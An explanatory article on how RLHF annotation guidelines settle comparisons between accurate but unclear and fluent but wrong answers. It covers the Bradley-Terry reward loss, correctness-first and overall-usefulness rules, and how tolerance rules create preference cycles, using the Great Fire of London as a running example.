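# How preference guidelines choose between accurate but unclear and fluent but wrong answers

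## How a comparison between two answers becomes a reward

Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, then marks the better one. The rater may be a paid contractor, a user of the product or another language model, called an LLM judge. Written annotation guidelines set out how raters should decide. The developer uses a large number of these judgements to build a way of scoring answers, then trains the chat model towards answers that score well.

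Raters have a hard choice when one answer is accurate but difficult to read and the other reads well but contains a factual error. Two such answers are a conflict pair. Some guidelines tell raters to put correctness first and consider the writing only when the answers are equally accurate. Others ask for a single judgement of which answer helps more, and others have raters score accuracy and clarity on separate scales. Knowing how a label is used after the rater gives it helps in comparing these rules, because the label leaves out most of the rater's reasoning.

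### Four answers to one question

One example question is when the Great Fire of London happened. London Museum's *The Great Fire of London* dates it to 2–6 September 1666. Some accounts stop at the 5th because most of the remaining fires were out during that day, with a final isolated one at Bishopsgate at around 5am on the 6th, according to *The fire*, an online timeline from The Great Fire of London. Here are four made-up answers.

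| Answer | Text | Facts | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The fire, the Great one in London, that was in 1666, September, and it being the 2nd when it began it was the 6th by the end of it. | Right | Clumsy |
| B | The Great Fire of London broke out in September 1665. It began in a bakery on Pudding Lane and burned for four days, leaving around 100,000 people homeless. | Wrong year | Polished |
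| C | The Great Fire of London burned from 2 to 6 September 1666. | Right | Clear, as a sentence |
| D | Great Fire of London. • Began: 2 September 1666 • Ended: 6 September 1666 | Right | Clear, as a list |

A and B are the conflict pair.

### From prompt to trained model

The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, takes its standard recipe from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains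 six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair, labeled with its winner, is a preference pair.

The researchers trained a reward model on the preference pairs. This is a language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number. In the last step, the chat model, now called the policy, answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned starting model kept the policy's answers close to the kind of text that the reward model could score reliably.

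No rater reads the answers in that last step, so if the reward model gives high scores to polished falsehoods, the policy will produce more of them and nothing in that step will correct the error.

Comparisons are a smaller part of training than they were in 2022. The RLHF Book describes them as one method alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check (of a mathematical result, say) supplies the reward. In that scheme, preference training is mostly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 8*, say that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. The London question has a right answer, but it can also be answered more or less clearly, and a single label has to cover both correctness and clarity.

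### The formula and its loss

A reward model has to give each answer a number, and the label supplies only a winner. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The rewards of the two answers are $r_A$ and $r_B$, and their difference is the reward gap. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

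The formula uses probabilities because raters are not consistent, even with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the task was to judge how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, which depends a good deal on taste. One would hope that raters are more consistent on factual questions, such as the date of a fire. Still, the contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study, who worked on many kinds of prompts, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

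Training fits the rewards to the labels by lowering a loss, which for a single pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $w$ is the answer that won, $l$ the one that lost, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose an early version of the reward model gives A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 1.5. The gap is −1, so the formula gives A a 27% chance of winning. The rater marks A. The loss is then −log 0.269, or 1.31, and training changes the model's parameters to bring it down, by raising A's reward, lowering B's, or both. When the gap reaches +1, A's chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Had the rater marked B instead, the loss would have been 0.31 at the outset, and training would have widened B's lead.

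The strength of the push on the gap equals the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite preference. This is 0.73 at a gap of −1, 0.27 at +1, and 0.02 at +4, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin change it very little.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, DPO, that does not need a separate reward model. DPO uses this same loss but replaces the reward with the policy's log-probability for an answer, measured against that of a reference model. It trains on the same labels, so the choice of guideline matters just as much.

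The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. A pair of excellent answers can therefore have the same difference in reward as a pair of dreadful ones.

The gap also measures how reliably raters pick one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. If three raters in four choose A over B, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, about 1.1. If every rater prefers C to a copy of C with "September" misspelt, the labels push that gap wider than the one between 1666 and 1665, although the misspelling harms nobody. Some rating scales do record how much better the winner is. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale used in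 early work on language models, and notes that the researchers still reduced its grades to a binary signal when they trained the reward model.

### What the label leaves out

Suppose the rater marked A over B because of the year. The training data record the prompt, the two texts and the fact that A won, but not the rater's reason. Unlike B, A is also one sentence long, leaves out the bakery and is clumsy, so the result fits a preference for any of these features. The reward model needs many pairs in which the features do not all occur together before it has any basis for crediting the date. Lambert's slides list what a single reward has to capture, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the interface on the screen.

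An answer wins by being judged better than the other answer in its pair, so it can win without being good. Lambert points out that both answers may be right or both may be wrong.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, divide the reasons behind a judge's choice into perception, meaning how the judge compares two answers on one attribute such as clarity or correctness, and prioritisation, meaning how much each attribute counts in the final choice. They asked 21 LLM judges to pick the overall winner in pairs of answers and, separately, to compare the answers on 87 attributes. In the main analysis, which left out two judges with severe position bias, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 selected cases, with 92.8% agreement on attributes and 57.6% on winners, but this sample is too small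 to rely on.

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from judges weighing the same qualities differently. Accuracy is an exception, because when judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. In the conflict pair, a rater who marks B may have missed the wrong year, or may have noticed it and still preferred B for its prose. The label is the same either way, but a rater who missed the error needs a way to check dates, and one who accepted it needs a different rule.

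The rater may also have had no reason for the choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts labels by origin. Some reflect a genuine preference, some a preference the rater formed on the spot from whatever stood out, and some no preference at all, while others result from a fault in the measurement. An indifferent rater's click looks the same in the data as an expert's.

### Accuracy, clarity and polish

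Accuracy here means whether an answer's statements are true. Clarity is how easily the intended reader can understand and use the answer. Polish is fluency, confident tone, formatting and anything else in the presentation that can change without changing the facts.

Clarity and polish are easy to confuse because they often occur together. D's bullet points are polish, and they add clarity for a reader who wants to copy out two dates, but for most readers they add nothing to C. B is both polished and clear, so readers easily take in the wrong year.

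Some evidence suggests that polish affects ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Participants had first scored how much different attributes mattered to them from 0 to 100, giving factuality an average of 88.7 and fluency 86.8. Yet among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as the researchers' text measures of the surveyed attributes. Those measures are crude, since counting features of a text is a poor way to detect whether it is true, and the models are old. The researchers also found that people who prioritised an attribute did favour models that others saw as strong on it. The link between surface features and ratings fits older psychological research, which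 they cite, in which ease of reading shapes impressions of quality whatever the substance, but it does not show that people ignore facts.

Accuracy and clarity are not fully separable either. Every statement in the reply "The plague year was 1665, and it was the September after, the 2nd to the 6th, that had the fire" is true, but a reader in a hurry will come away thinking the fire was in 1665. Ouyang and colleagues used a definition of honesty under which a model should neither fabricate information nor mislead the user. This reply fabricates nothing but arguably misleads. A guideline that puts accuracy first has to specify whether an answer is accurate when its sentences are true or when the reader ends up with a true belief. Bad writing counts against an answer's accuracy only under the second definition.

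### The four cases a guideline has to settle

The conflict pair, A against B, is the central one, but it can be nearly invisible in the data. If one rater ranks the London answers C, D, A, B and another ranks them C, D, B, A, they disagree about whether a wrong year is worse than bad prose but still agree on five of the six pairs. An overall agreement rate, such as the 73% reported by Ouyang and colleagues, is therefore very weak evidence of how raters handle conflict pairs.

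A guideline also has to handle cases where a small error comes with a large gain in clarity. If B said the fire burned "from 2 to 5 September 1666" and the rest of its prose stayed the same, it would be off by a single day because of one isolated outbreak before dawn, and some raters would not call that an error. A rule that always prefers a clumsy but accurate answer to an inaccurate one would still pick A. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say how large an error must be to decide the comparison, or how much clarity is enough to outweigh an error.

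C and D are both good answers, so a rater may have no preference between them. A five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle lets the rater record a tie. A scale with an even number of points, like the eight-point one, forces the rater to pick a winner anyway. The basic Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, though extensions of it do.

The rater might see B next to a clumsy answer that also gives 1665. B is the better written of the two wrong answers, so marking it as the winner is accurate in that respect, but the reward model then receives a label based only on the writing. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had annotators compare model answers in an audit and let them choose "both bad / cannot judge" as well as A, B or tie. The audit put correctness first and counted length, fluency, politeness and formatting only between answers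 that were otherwise equal. The fourth label keeps polished errors from winning by default, but it doesn't separate answers that the annotator knows are wrong from answers that the annotator could not assess.

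## The case for putting correctness first

Under the correctness-first rule, the rater first compares the accuracy of the two answers. The more accurate answer wins, however badly it reads. If they are equally accurate, the clearer one wins. If they are also equally clear, the pair is a tie, provided the guideline allows ties. This ordering is called lexicographic, and it works much as a dictionary does, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

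A therefore beats B. Only A has the right year, so B's better prose isn't considered. The four London answers form six pairs, and accuracy settles only the three that contain B. A, C and D all have the right dates, so the writing decides the other three pairs. C and D both beat A, and C against D is a tie or a matter of taste. Training a reward model on all six pairs gives it evidence about clumsy sentences as well as wrong years.

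### Guidelines that adopt the rule or come close

The human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* used nearly this rule. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a search snippet or a supposed answer key, and some pointed to a wrong answer. Style counted only when two answers tied on both correctness and "signal handling", meaning how well the model dealt with the hint.

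A looser version of the rule appears in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a small model to answer in keeping with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Three senior scholars compared different versions of the model on 150 questions. They saw the answers as raw text, with the formatting symbols showing, and were told to judge content rather than presentation. The guidelines list six criteria "in approximate order of priority": factual correctness, consistency with the framework, faithfulness to the question, completeness, quality of reasoning and overall usefulness. Minor differences of style should generally not decide a comparison unless they materially affect the answer's quality. A separate list covers critical errors, such as invented quotations and fabricated statistics, which typically outweigh an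 answer's other merits. Because the guidelines are hedged, a thorough answer with a small mistake could beat a thin one with none, which the strict rule would not allow.

The scholars did not agree much under this order of priority. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.142. Many of the questions concerned contested religious and ethical matters, so this is a poor test of how people apply a rule about facts. Longer answers also tended to win. The models trained on the new data wrote more than twice as many words as the baseline (averages of 340 and 335 against 152), and they were more likely to win when the difference in length was greater. Completeness was one of the criteria, so some of those wins may well have been deserved, but Sencar and colleagues could not rule out a separate effect of verbosity.

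A guideline can tell judges to ignore style without putting correctness first. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the downsides of safety training across languages, uses an LLM judge whose prompt forbids rewarding or penalising writing style "as long as the content is helpful". The prompt's first guideline is to prefer the answer that refuses less of the request. Correctness appears later, in the definition of helpfulness, alongside conciseness, which includes clarity. A judge following this prompt could choose a full answer that contains an error over a partial refusal that is correct.

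### Why accuracy might deserve priority

Someone who asks when the Great Fire happened does not know the date. They can see that A is clumsy and can reread it or ask for a clearer version, but nothing in B shows them that 1665 is wrong. Users can therefore protect themselves against bad writing much better than against a fluent error, and the rater may be the last person with a reason to check. The harm from an error depends on what the user does next. A wrong year might lose somebody a point in a quiz, while a wrong dose of a medicine could put them in hospital, and the rater usually does not know who will rely on such answers. This argument depends on the rater catching the error, and raters often miss errors too.

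Writing is also easier to repair than facts. An editor could turn A into C without knowing any history, because A already contains all the facts in C. To repair B, the editor would have to suspect that something was wrong, work out which claim it was and look up the right year. Sencar and colleagues divided the work in a similar way when they prepared their training examples, and they treated factual accuracy as a threshold requirement. A language model tidied the grammar, formatting and style of the finished answers but was not allowed to change their claims. When a draft had fundamental factual or normative deficiencies, the experts typically wrote a new answer. This is how one team worked, not a measurement of the effort each repair takes, and the language model's edits dealt only with surface faults. An explanation with its steps in the wrong order can take as much thought to fix as a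 wrong fact.

Third, other people can check the labels. If a rater marks B over A, an auditor can look up the year and show that the label breaks the rule. Under a rule that lets raters weigh accuracy against prose, the rater can always reply that B's better prose outweighed its error. The audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* gives some idea of how consistent the labels can be. Across 1,500 pairs, the annotators' choices matched those of an automatic scorer 94.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.92. Agreement was at least 97% where annotators compared two single answers and 88% where they judged several answers from each model together. They marked 36.5% of the pairs as ties, although the guideline let them use style to separate equally correct answers.

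Those figures are flattering because the annotators could see the reference answer. The audit shows that people who know the right answer can apply a correctness-first rule much as a program would. It does not show that they would have found the errors themselves. Because only one annotator judged each pair, it also cannot show how often two people would agree.

### Programs and gates

On some tasks, a program can compare the accuracy of responses. The automatic scorer in that audit extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the reference. Option letters had to match, and numbers had to fall within 0.0001 of the right value. The program marked a response wrong if it could not find a final answer, so a correct answer counted only if it was presented clearly enough for the program to find.

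A program can sometimes check only part of what matters. *Sage* (2026) is about translating ordinary mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Its main measure counts a translation as successful only if the statement is well-typed in Lean, which a program can verify, and a separate judge approves its meaning. The judge is necessary because a well-typed statement can express the wrong theorem.

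Conditions like these are gates, and an answer has to pass each one to count at all. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a benchmark with two gates. Models receive a document and a request about it, and LLM judges check whether the document supports the answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes an updated version in which a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as inaccurate. The judges also disqualify answers that do not properly address the request and count them as inaccurate.

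The second gate exists because a model can avoid errors by saying very little. In one example from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a user asks for a summary of the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. The disqualified answer says that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The report supports all of this, but the answer says too little to be useful.

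The correctness-first rule has the same weakness. "The Great Fire of London happened in the seventeenth century" contains no error, so it beats B, but on a literal reading of the rule it would also beat a full, well-organised history of the fire with one mistake. A guideline can deal with this by requiring answers to address the question before raters compare their accuracy, or by counting serious omissions as inaccuracy. Both approaches require some judgement of usefulness before accuracy can decide the result.

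Automatic gates also let errors through, so a strict criterion can be fairly loose in practice. When the FACTS researchers tested their judges against human ratings of 320 answers, the two judge models they adopted had F1 scores of 46 and 50 out of 100 on the inaccurate answers. F1 combines the share of inaccurate answers that a judge caught with the share of its rejections that were right. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

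### The trivial slip

The strict rule looks worst when the error hardly matters, as in the version of B that is off by one day. A defender could accept that A still wins, arguing that raters who start excusing errors will excuse too many.

Long answers make that position harder to defend. Suppose each claim a model makes has an independent 98% chance of being right. An answer with 30 claims then has only a 55% chance of being free of errors. A rule that always prefers an error-free answer to one with an error would therefore favour short answers even when each claim is equally reliable, and training would push the model to say less.

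One option is to grade errors by severity. *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of writing ability, deducts one or two points for a factual error, depending on how bad it is. But it deducts the same for inconsistencies of format or tone, so an answer loses no more points for a wrong date than for a change of narrator. Any rule that only subtracts points also lets good writing make up for factual errors, so correctness no longer comes first.

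The more common reply is to add a tolerance, so that raters ignore differences in accuracy up to a set size and choose the clearer answer in those pairs. When the difference is larger, they still choose the more accurate answer. OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT contractors contained an exception of this form. A tolerance can make the judgements contradict one another, even though it seems like a small change, particularly if accuracy scores are rough to begin with.

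### How a tolerance produces a cycle

Take three answers to the same question, with accuracy and clarity each scored from 1 to 5, and a tolerance of 1 point.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 5 |

X and Y differ by one point in accuracy, which is within the tolerance, so the clearer answer, Y, wins. Y and Z also differ by one point, and Z wins because it is clearer. But X and Z differ by two points, which exceeds the tolerance, so the more accurate answer, X, wins. Each answer loses to one of the others, so there is no best answer.

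The structure comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than 3 points, the employer hires the one with the higher score. If not, the employer hires the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and showed with three alternatives that it can lead to a cycle. He thought the rule especially appealing when the more important quality is hard to measure, which is also the best reason for a tolerance in a preference guideline.

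Tversky then looked for such cycles in real choices. He offered 18 students gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Eight of them took the bigger prize in most choices between neighbouring gambles but the better odds when choosing between the two extremes. He invited those eight back for five weekly sessions. Six of them chose in cycles, and for five the departure from consistent ordering was statistically significant. One student explained that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the odds when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to inconsistency, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

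The sample was tiny, and Tversky had selected participants because they showed the pattern. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences. That dispute concerns how people choose without instructions, whereas a guideline with a tolerance instructs raters to choose this way. The more faithfully they follow it, the more reliably X, Y and Z will form a cycle.

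### What the reward model does with the cycle

A single reward per answer cannot represent these preferences. If Y's reward is higher than X's and Z's is higher than Y's, then Z's must be higher than X's, and the third label says the opposite. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, make this point about the Bradley-Terry model in general. For one comparison of each pair, the loss is

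$$L = -\log\sigma(r_Y - r_X) - \log\sigma(r_Z - r_Y) - \log\sigma(r_X - r_Z)$$

The three reward gaps always add up to zero, so widening one in the direction of its label must narrow or reverse at least one of the others. The loss rises faster when a gap goes below zero than it falls when a gap goes above, so the total loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. Equal rewards give a total loss of 3 log 2, or about 2.08, while rewards of 2 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z give gaps of −1, −1 and 2 and a total loss of 2.75. The best fit therefore gives every answer a 50% chance against every other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, likewise found that Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences.

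The labels cancel out, including the one that ranked X above Z because Z was too inaccurate. The tolerance was supposed to affect only small errors, but here it has removed the penalty for a larger one.

The scores are equal only if the three pairs are equally common in the data. If the X–Z pair appears twice as often as each of the others, the best fit puts X 0.84 above Z, with Y halfway between them. The reward model then ranks the answers by accuracy and gets both tolerated pairs wrong. The answer the policy learns to prefer would depend on how often each pair happens to appear in the data.

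Developers might never notice the cycle. Raters who have to put X, Y and Z in a single ranking must break the guideline for at least one pair, but the ranking will look orderly. If each prompt comes with only one pair of answers, no cycle can appear within a prompt. Across prompts, though, the reward model would still learn from some pairs that clarity beats a one-point lead in accuracy and from others that it loses to a two-point lead. It can't satisfy both by giving each answer a single score when the answers are like X, Y and Z.

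Models can be trained to represent cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues give each answer a list of numbers instead of a single number, and calculate the preference between two answers from their lists. Their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues combine an ordinary reward with a component of this kind, and report a modest improvement on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

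But the policy still has to produce an answer, and a correct description of the cycle does not determine which one. Methods of this type often train towards a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no alternative beats on average. If the three preferences are equally strong, the equilibrium is to give X, Y and Z each a third of the time. Anyone who adopted the guideline to put correctness first would hardly want Z, the least accurate of the three, in a third of the replies.

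A simpler solution is to measure the tolerance from a fixed standard instead of from the other answer. Suppose an accuracy of 4 or more counts as accurate enough, and any answer that meets this standard beats any answer that doesn't. X and Y pass, Z fails, and Y ranks ahead of X because it is clearer. The order is Y, X, Z, which a single reward can represent. The automatic scorer's margin of 0.0001 works this way, since it applies to the distance between a response and the reference.

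The accuracy threshold brings back some of the harshness of the strict rule. A drop in accuracy from 5 to 4 carries no penalty, but a drop from 4 to 3 makes Z lose to X, even though Z is much clearer. Raters also have to know how accurate each answer is, whereas a direct comparison would only require them to know which is more accurate. Someone must also set the threshold for each kind of question. An answer that dates the end of the Great Fire a day early would probably be accurate enough for a curious tourist, but not for a historian compiling a timeline.

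## The case for judging overall usefulness

Under the overall-usefulness rule, nobody has to set an accuracy threshold in advance. The rater reads both answers, weighs accuracy, clarity and anything else that matters for the request, and decides how much any error should count. The rater then marks the answer that helps more.

Most published guidelines name some qualities, rank them roughly, and leave hard cases to the rater. OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT contractors are a good place to start, because OpenAI used two different rankings in the same project and others later borrowed from the text.

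### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

When the contractors judged answers for training, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that priority for the final evaluations of the models.

In OpenAI's final-evaluation instructions, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. Examples of helpfulness include writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. Clarity therefore comes under helpfulness and accuracy under truthfulness, so which criterion ranks higher matters a great deal when one answer is accurate but unclear and the other is fluent but wrong.

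In most final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. The exception was when the other answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task.

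If helpfulness ranks first, B probably beats A. Both address the question about the fire, but B is clearer, and its wrong year counts against truthfulness, which ranks lower. However, a rater could reasonably object that a wrong year doesn't help someone who wants to know when the fire happened, and mark A as more helpful. Raters therefore have to decide whether a false answer can be helpful before they can use the order to choose between A and B.

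With truthfulness first, A wins. The question isn't high-stakes, and a generous rater might call B much more helpful, but B is more than slightly untruthful because it gets the year wrong, which is the main thing the user asked for. If B gave the dates as 2 to 5 September 1666, the exception could apply, and B would win if the rater thought its prose made it much more helpful. If the question were about a dose of medicine, the accurate answer would win however small the other answer's error. Like other tolerances, this exception can produce cycles in the rankings.

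The customer-assistant question is less reliable here than it looks. A contractor who knows that the fire was in 1666 would rather receive A, but one who doesn't would rather receive B and would be satisfied with it. The question works only if raters check the date first, which people seldom do when an assistant gives them an answer.

### What other guidelines mean by "helpful"

Lambert wrote *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and based it partly on OpenAI's guidelines. He made OpenAI's question for borderline cases the main test, defining "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters had to watch for answers that broke off partway, only promised to do the task, or turned into an invented conversation. False statements were not on the list, although raters who didn't know the subject were supposed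 to do some light research or skip the question. Two raters can disagree about which answer is better without either breaking the rule, since each is reporting a personal preference.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* is a template from a company that recruits people to produce training data. Raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. Helpfulness also came first in OpenAI's training data. Accuracy includes covering all the relevant information, so an answer can lose on accuracy by leaving something out. In one version of the workflow, raters write their own prompts within their area of expertise, which makes them more likely than a non-expert to spot an error. They also have to explain each ranking and any trade-offs. Mercor tells them to write open-ended prompts, so a question with a one-line answer, like the London one, would seldom come up.

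Anthropic gave its raters even less guidance. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had raters chat with a model and choose the "more helpful and honest" of two answers at each turn. They told the raters that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise largely let them define helpfulness for themselves. The researchers were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe what the word meant. They also thought that human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

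If lying isn't helpful, a rater who notices B's wrong year has a reason to choose A. But Bai and colleagues did not expect raters to do much fact-checking. Their raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though clicking on them would have revealed the problem.

### Overall judgements in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still collect preferences this way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers written with and without access to personal information about them, and had to "judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user". There is a good case for personal preference as the standard in that study, because the prompts came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studies how raters read the answers they compare, raters also judge only which response is more helpful.

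*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent example. The researchers collected preferences between long reports that AI systems had compiled from web sources. Sixteen raters, all with at least a master's degree, chose the report that better met the user's need "taken as a whole". The guidelines describe four qualities: alignment with the information need, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The researchers didn't assign weights to these qualities because they wanted the data to capture how people trade them off for different queries.

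They did, however, give raters a tie-breaking order for when the qualities conflict, with alignment first and coherence last. A rater who applied it to every conflict would hardly be weighing the qualities against each other, so the more often raters used the order, the less these labels reflect overall judgements.

Accuracy isn't one of the four qualities, but before the raters saw any reports, human reviewers and an LLM removed those with evident factual errors, disorganised citations or shallow reasoning. This screening eliminates many of the worst conflict pairs and leaves the rater to weigh the rest. It also partly addresses the main worry about the overall-usefulness rule, though a check for evident mistakes could miss an error such as a wrong year in a polished report.

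Some guidelines put fluency first. For *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four computer science students gave each response a single quality score from 1 to 5, considering first whether it was fluent, then whether it correctly addressed the instruction, and then whether it was meaningful, insightful or interesting. A fluent but wrong answer would probably outscore an accurate but unclear one. The order may have been meant mainly to catch broken output, since the scores were used to evaluate models and the description of fluency mentions gibberish. The same order would be a poor rule for training a model to answer factual questions.

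### Why an overall judgement might serve readers better

People ask chat models for very different things. In the prompt dataset for InstructGPT's reward model, about 46% of requests were for generated text such as stories, emails and advertisements, and only 15% were questions to answer. Someone who puts correctness first can fairly reply that two poems with no factual claims tie on accuracy, so the better-written one wins. This reply covers many creative requests.

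Putting accuracy first works less well when the task calls for some loss of precision. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a summary that a second-grade student can understand. Suppose one summary of the Great Fire says that it burned for four days, and another says that most of the fires were out on the fourth day but an isolated one broke out early on the fifth. The second is more accurate, but a seven-year-old may struggle to follow it. A rater judging overall usefulness can pick the first without having to decide whether it contains an error.

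Bad writing can also do the same damage as a false statement. Suppose a patient asks how long to wait between doses of a painkiller. One answer gives the right interval in a sentence so tangled that the patient misreads it and takes the next dose too early. The other states the interval clearly but gives the wrong year for the drug's release. Under the strict correctness-first rule, a rater must pick the tangled answer. OpenAI's exception doesn't apply because medical advice is a high-stakes domain, though a rater could still reach the right result by treating the tangled sentence as misleading.

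This example also weakens the argument that users can simply ask for a clearer version when the writing is bad. A patient who has misread a sentence has no reason to ask, because they think they have understood it.

Finally, a rater can consider the size of an error. One wrong date among 30 correct claims matters less than a wrong year in an answer that consists of little else, and a person can see that without a severity scale. A rater who weighs accuracy against clarity consistently will also avoid the cycles that a tolerance creates. In the earlier example, answer X scored 5 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, Y scored 4 and 3, and Z scored 3 and 5. Suppose that a rater in effect multiplies the accuracy score by some weight and adds the clarity score.

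| Weight on accuracy | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Z, Y, X |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | All equal |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | 14 | X, Y, Z |

Raters don't do these sums when they compare two answers, and their judgements needn't be additive. But any rater who treats each answer as having one overall value will rank the three consistently, and a reward model can represent that ranking with a single score per answer.

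### Hidden and inconsistent weights

Two raters with weights of 1 and 3 would rank the answers in opposite orders, and both would be following the guideline. If 60% of raters use a weight of 1 and the rest use 3, Z beats X in 60% of comparisons. For that pair alone, the reward model would learn to score Z about 0.41 above X, just as it would if every rater slightly preferred Z. It can't distinguish disagreement over how much accuracy matters from general uncertainty, and in both cases training rewards the less accurate answer.

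Raters often disagree under rules like these. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had taken part in the training work agreed with one another 73% of the time. Contractors who had not taken part agreed 77% of the time, even though they had not gone through the same screening test. The two projects used different prompts and answers, so the gap between them doesn't show that one set of instructions was better. The figures also don't show how much of the disagreement came from raters weighing qualities differently, since raters may also have missed errors or clicked carelessly. But Cao and colleagues found that judges often agree on the qualities of two answers and still choose different winners, which suggests that different weights account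 for some of the disagreement.

Disagreement matters less if the aim is to learn what people want, which is how Lambert's instructions define the task. One user may sincerely prefer a readable answer with a small slip, while another wants every date right, but a single reward model has to serve both. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, acknowledged that matching the contractors' average preference may not be desirable. It also explained that the researchers had influenced the labels through written instructions, feedback on specific examples and informal conversations, so the written guidelines contain only part of the rule the contractors applied.

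Researchers can estimate the weights afterwards, at least in part. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a model that predicts people's choices from 12 features of the answers and the personal information behind them. On 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, the largest weight went to the difference in the number of headings (0.65), which few people would put first in a guideline. Relative length (0.57) and the relevance of the personal information (0.39) came next.

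These weights describe correlations, and a longer answer may win because of what the extra text contains. None of the 12 features measured factual accuracy, so the model can't show how much accuracy participants would have given up for a better layout. The learned weights did predict choices better than a list of criteria alone. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices for people it had not been trained on, compared with 59.6% for an LLM judge that had criteria but no learned weights.

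Another option is to ask raters for their reasons, as Mercor's template does. Lv and colleagues required a short explanation of the main reason for each choice, but they used the explanations only for auditing and quality control, so the training signal still came from the choice alone. An auditor could at least identify raters who kept choosing reports for their prose.

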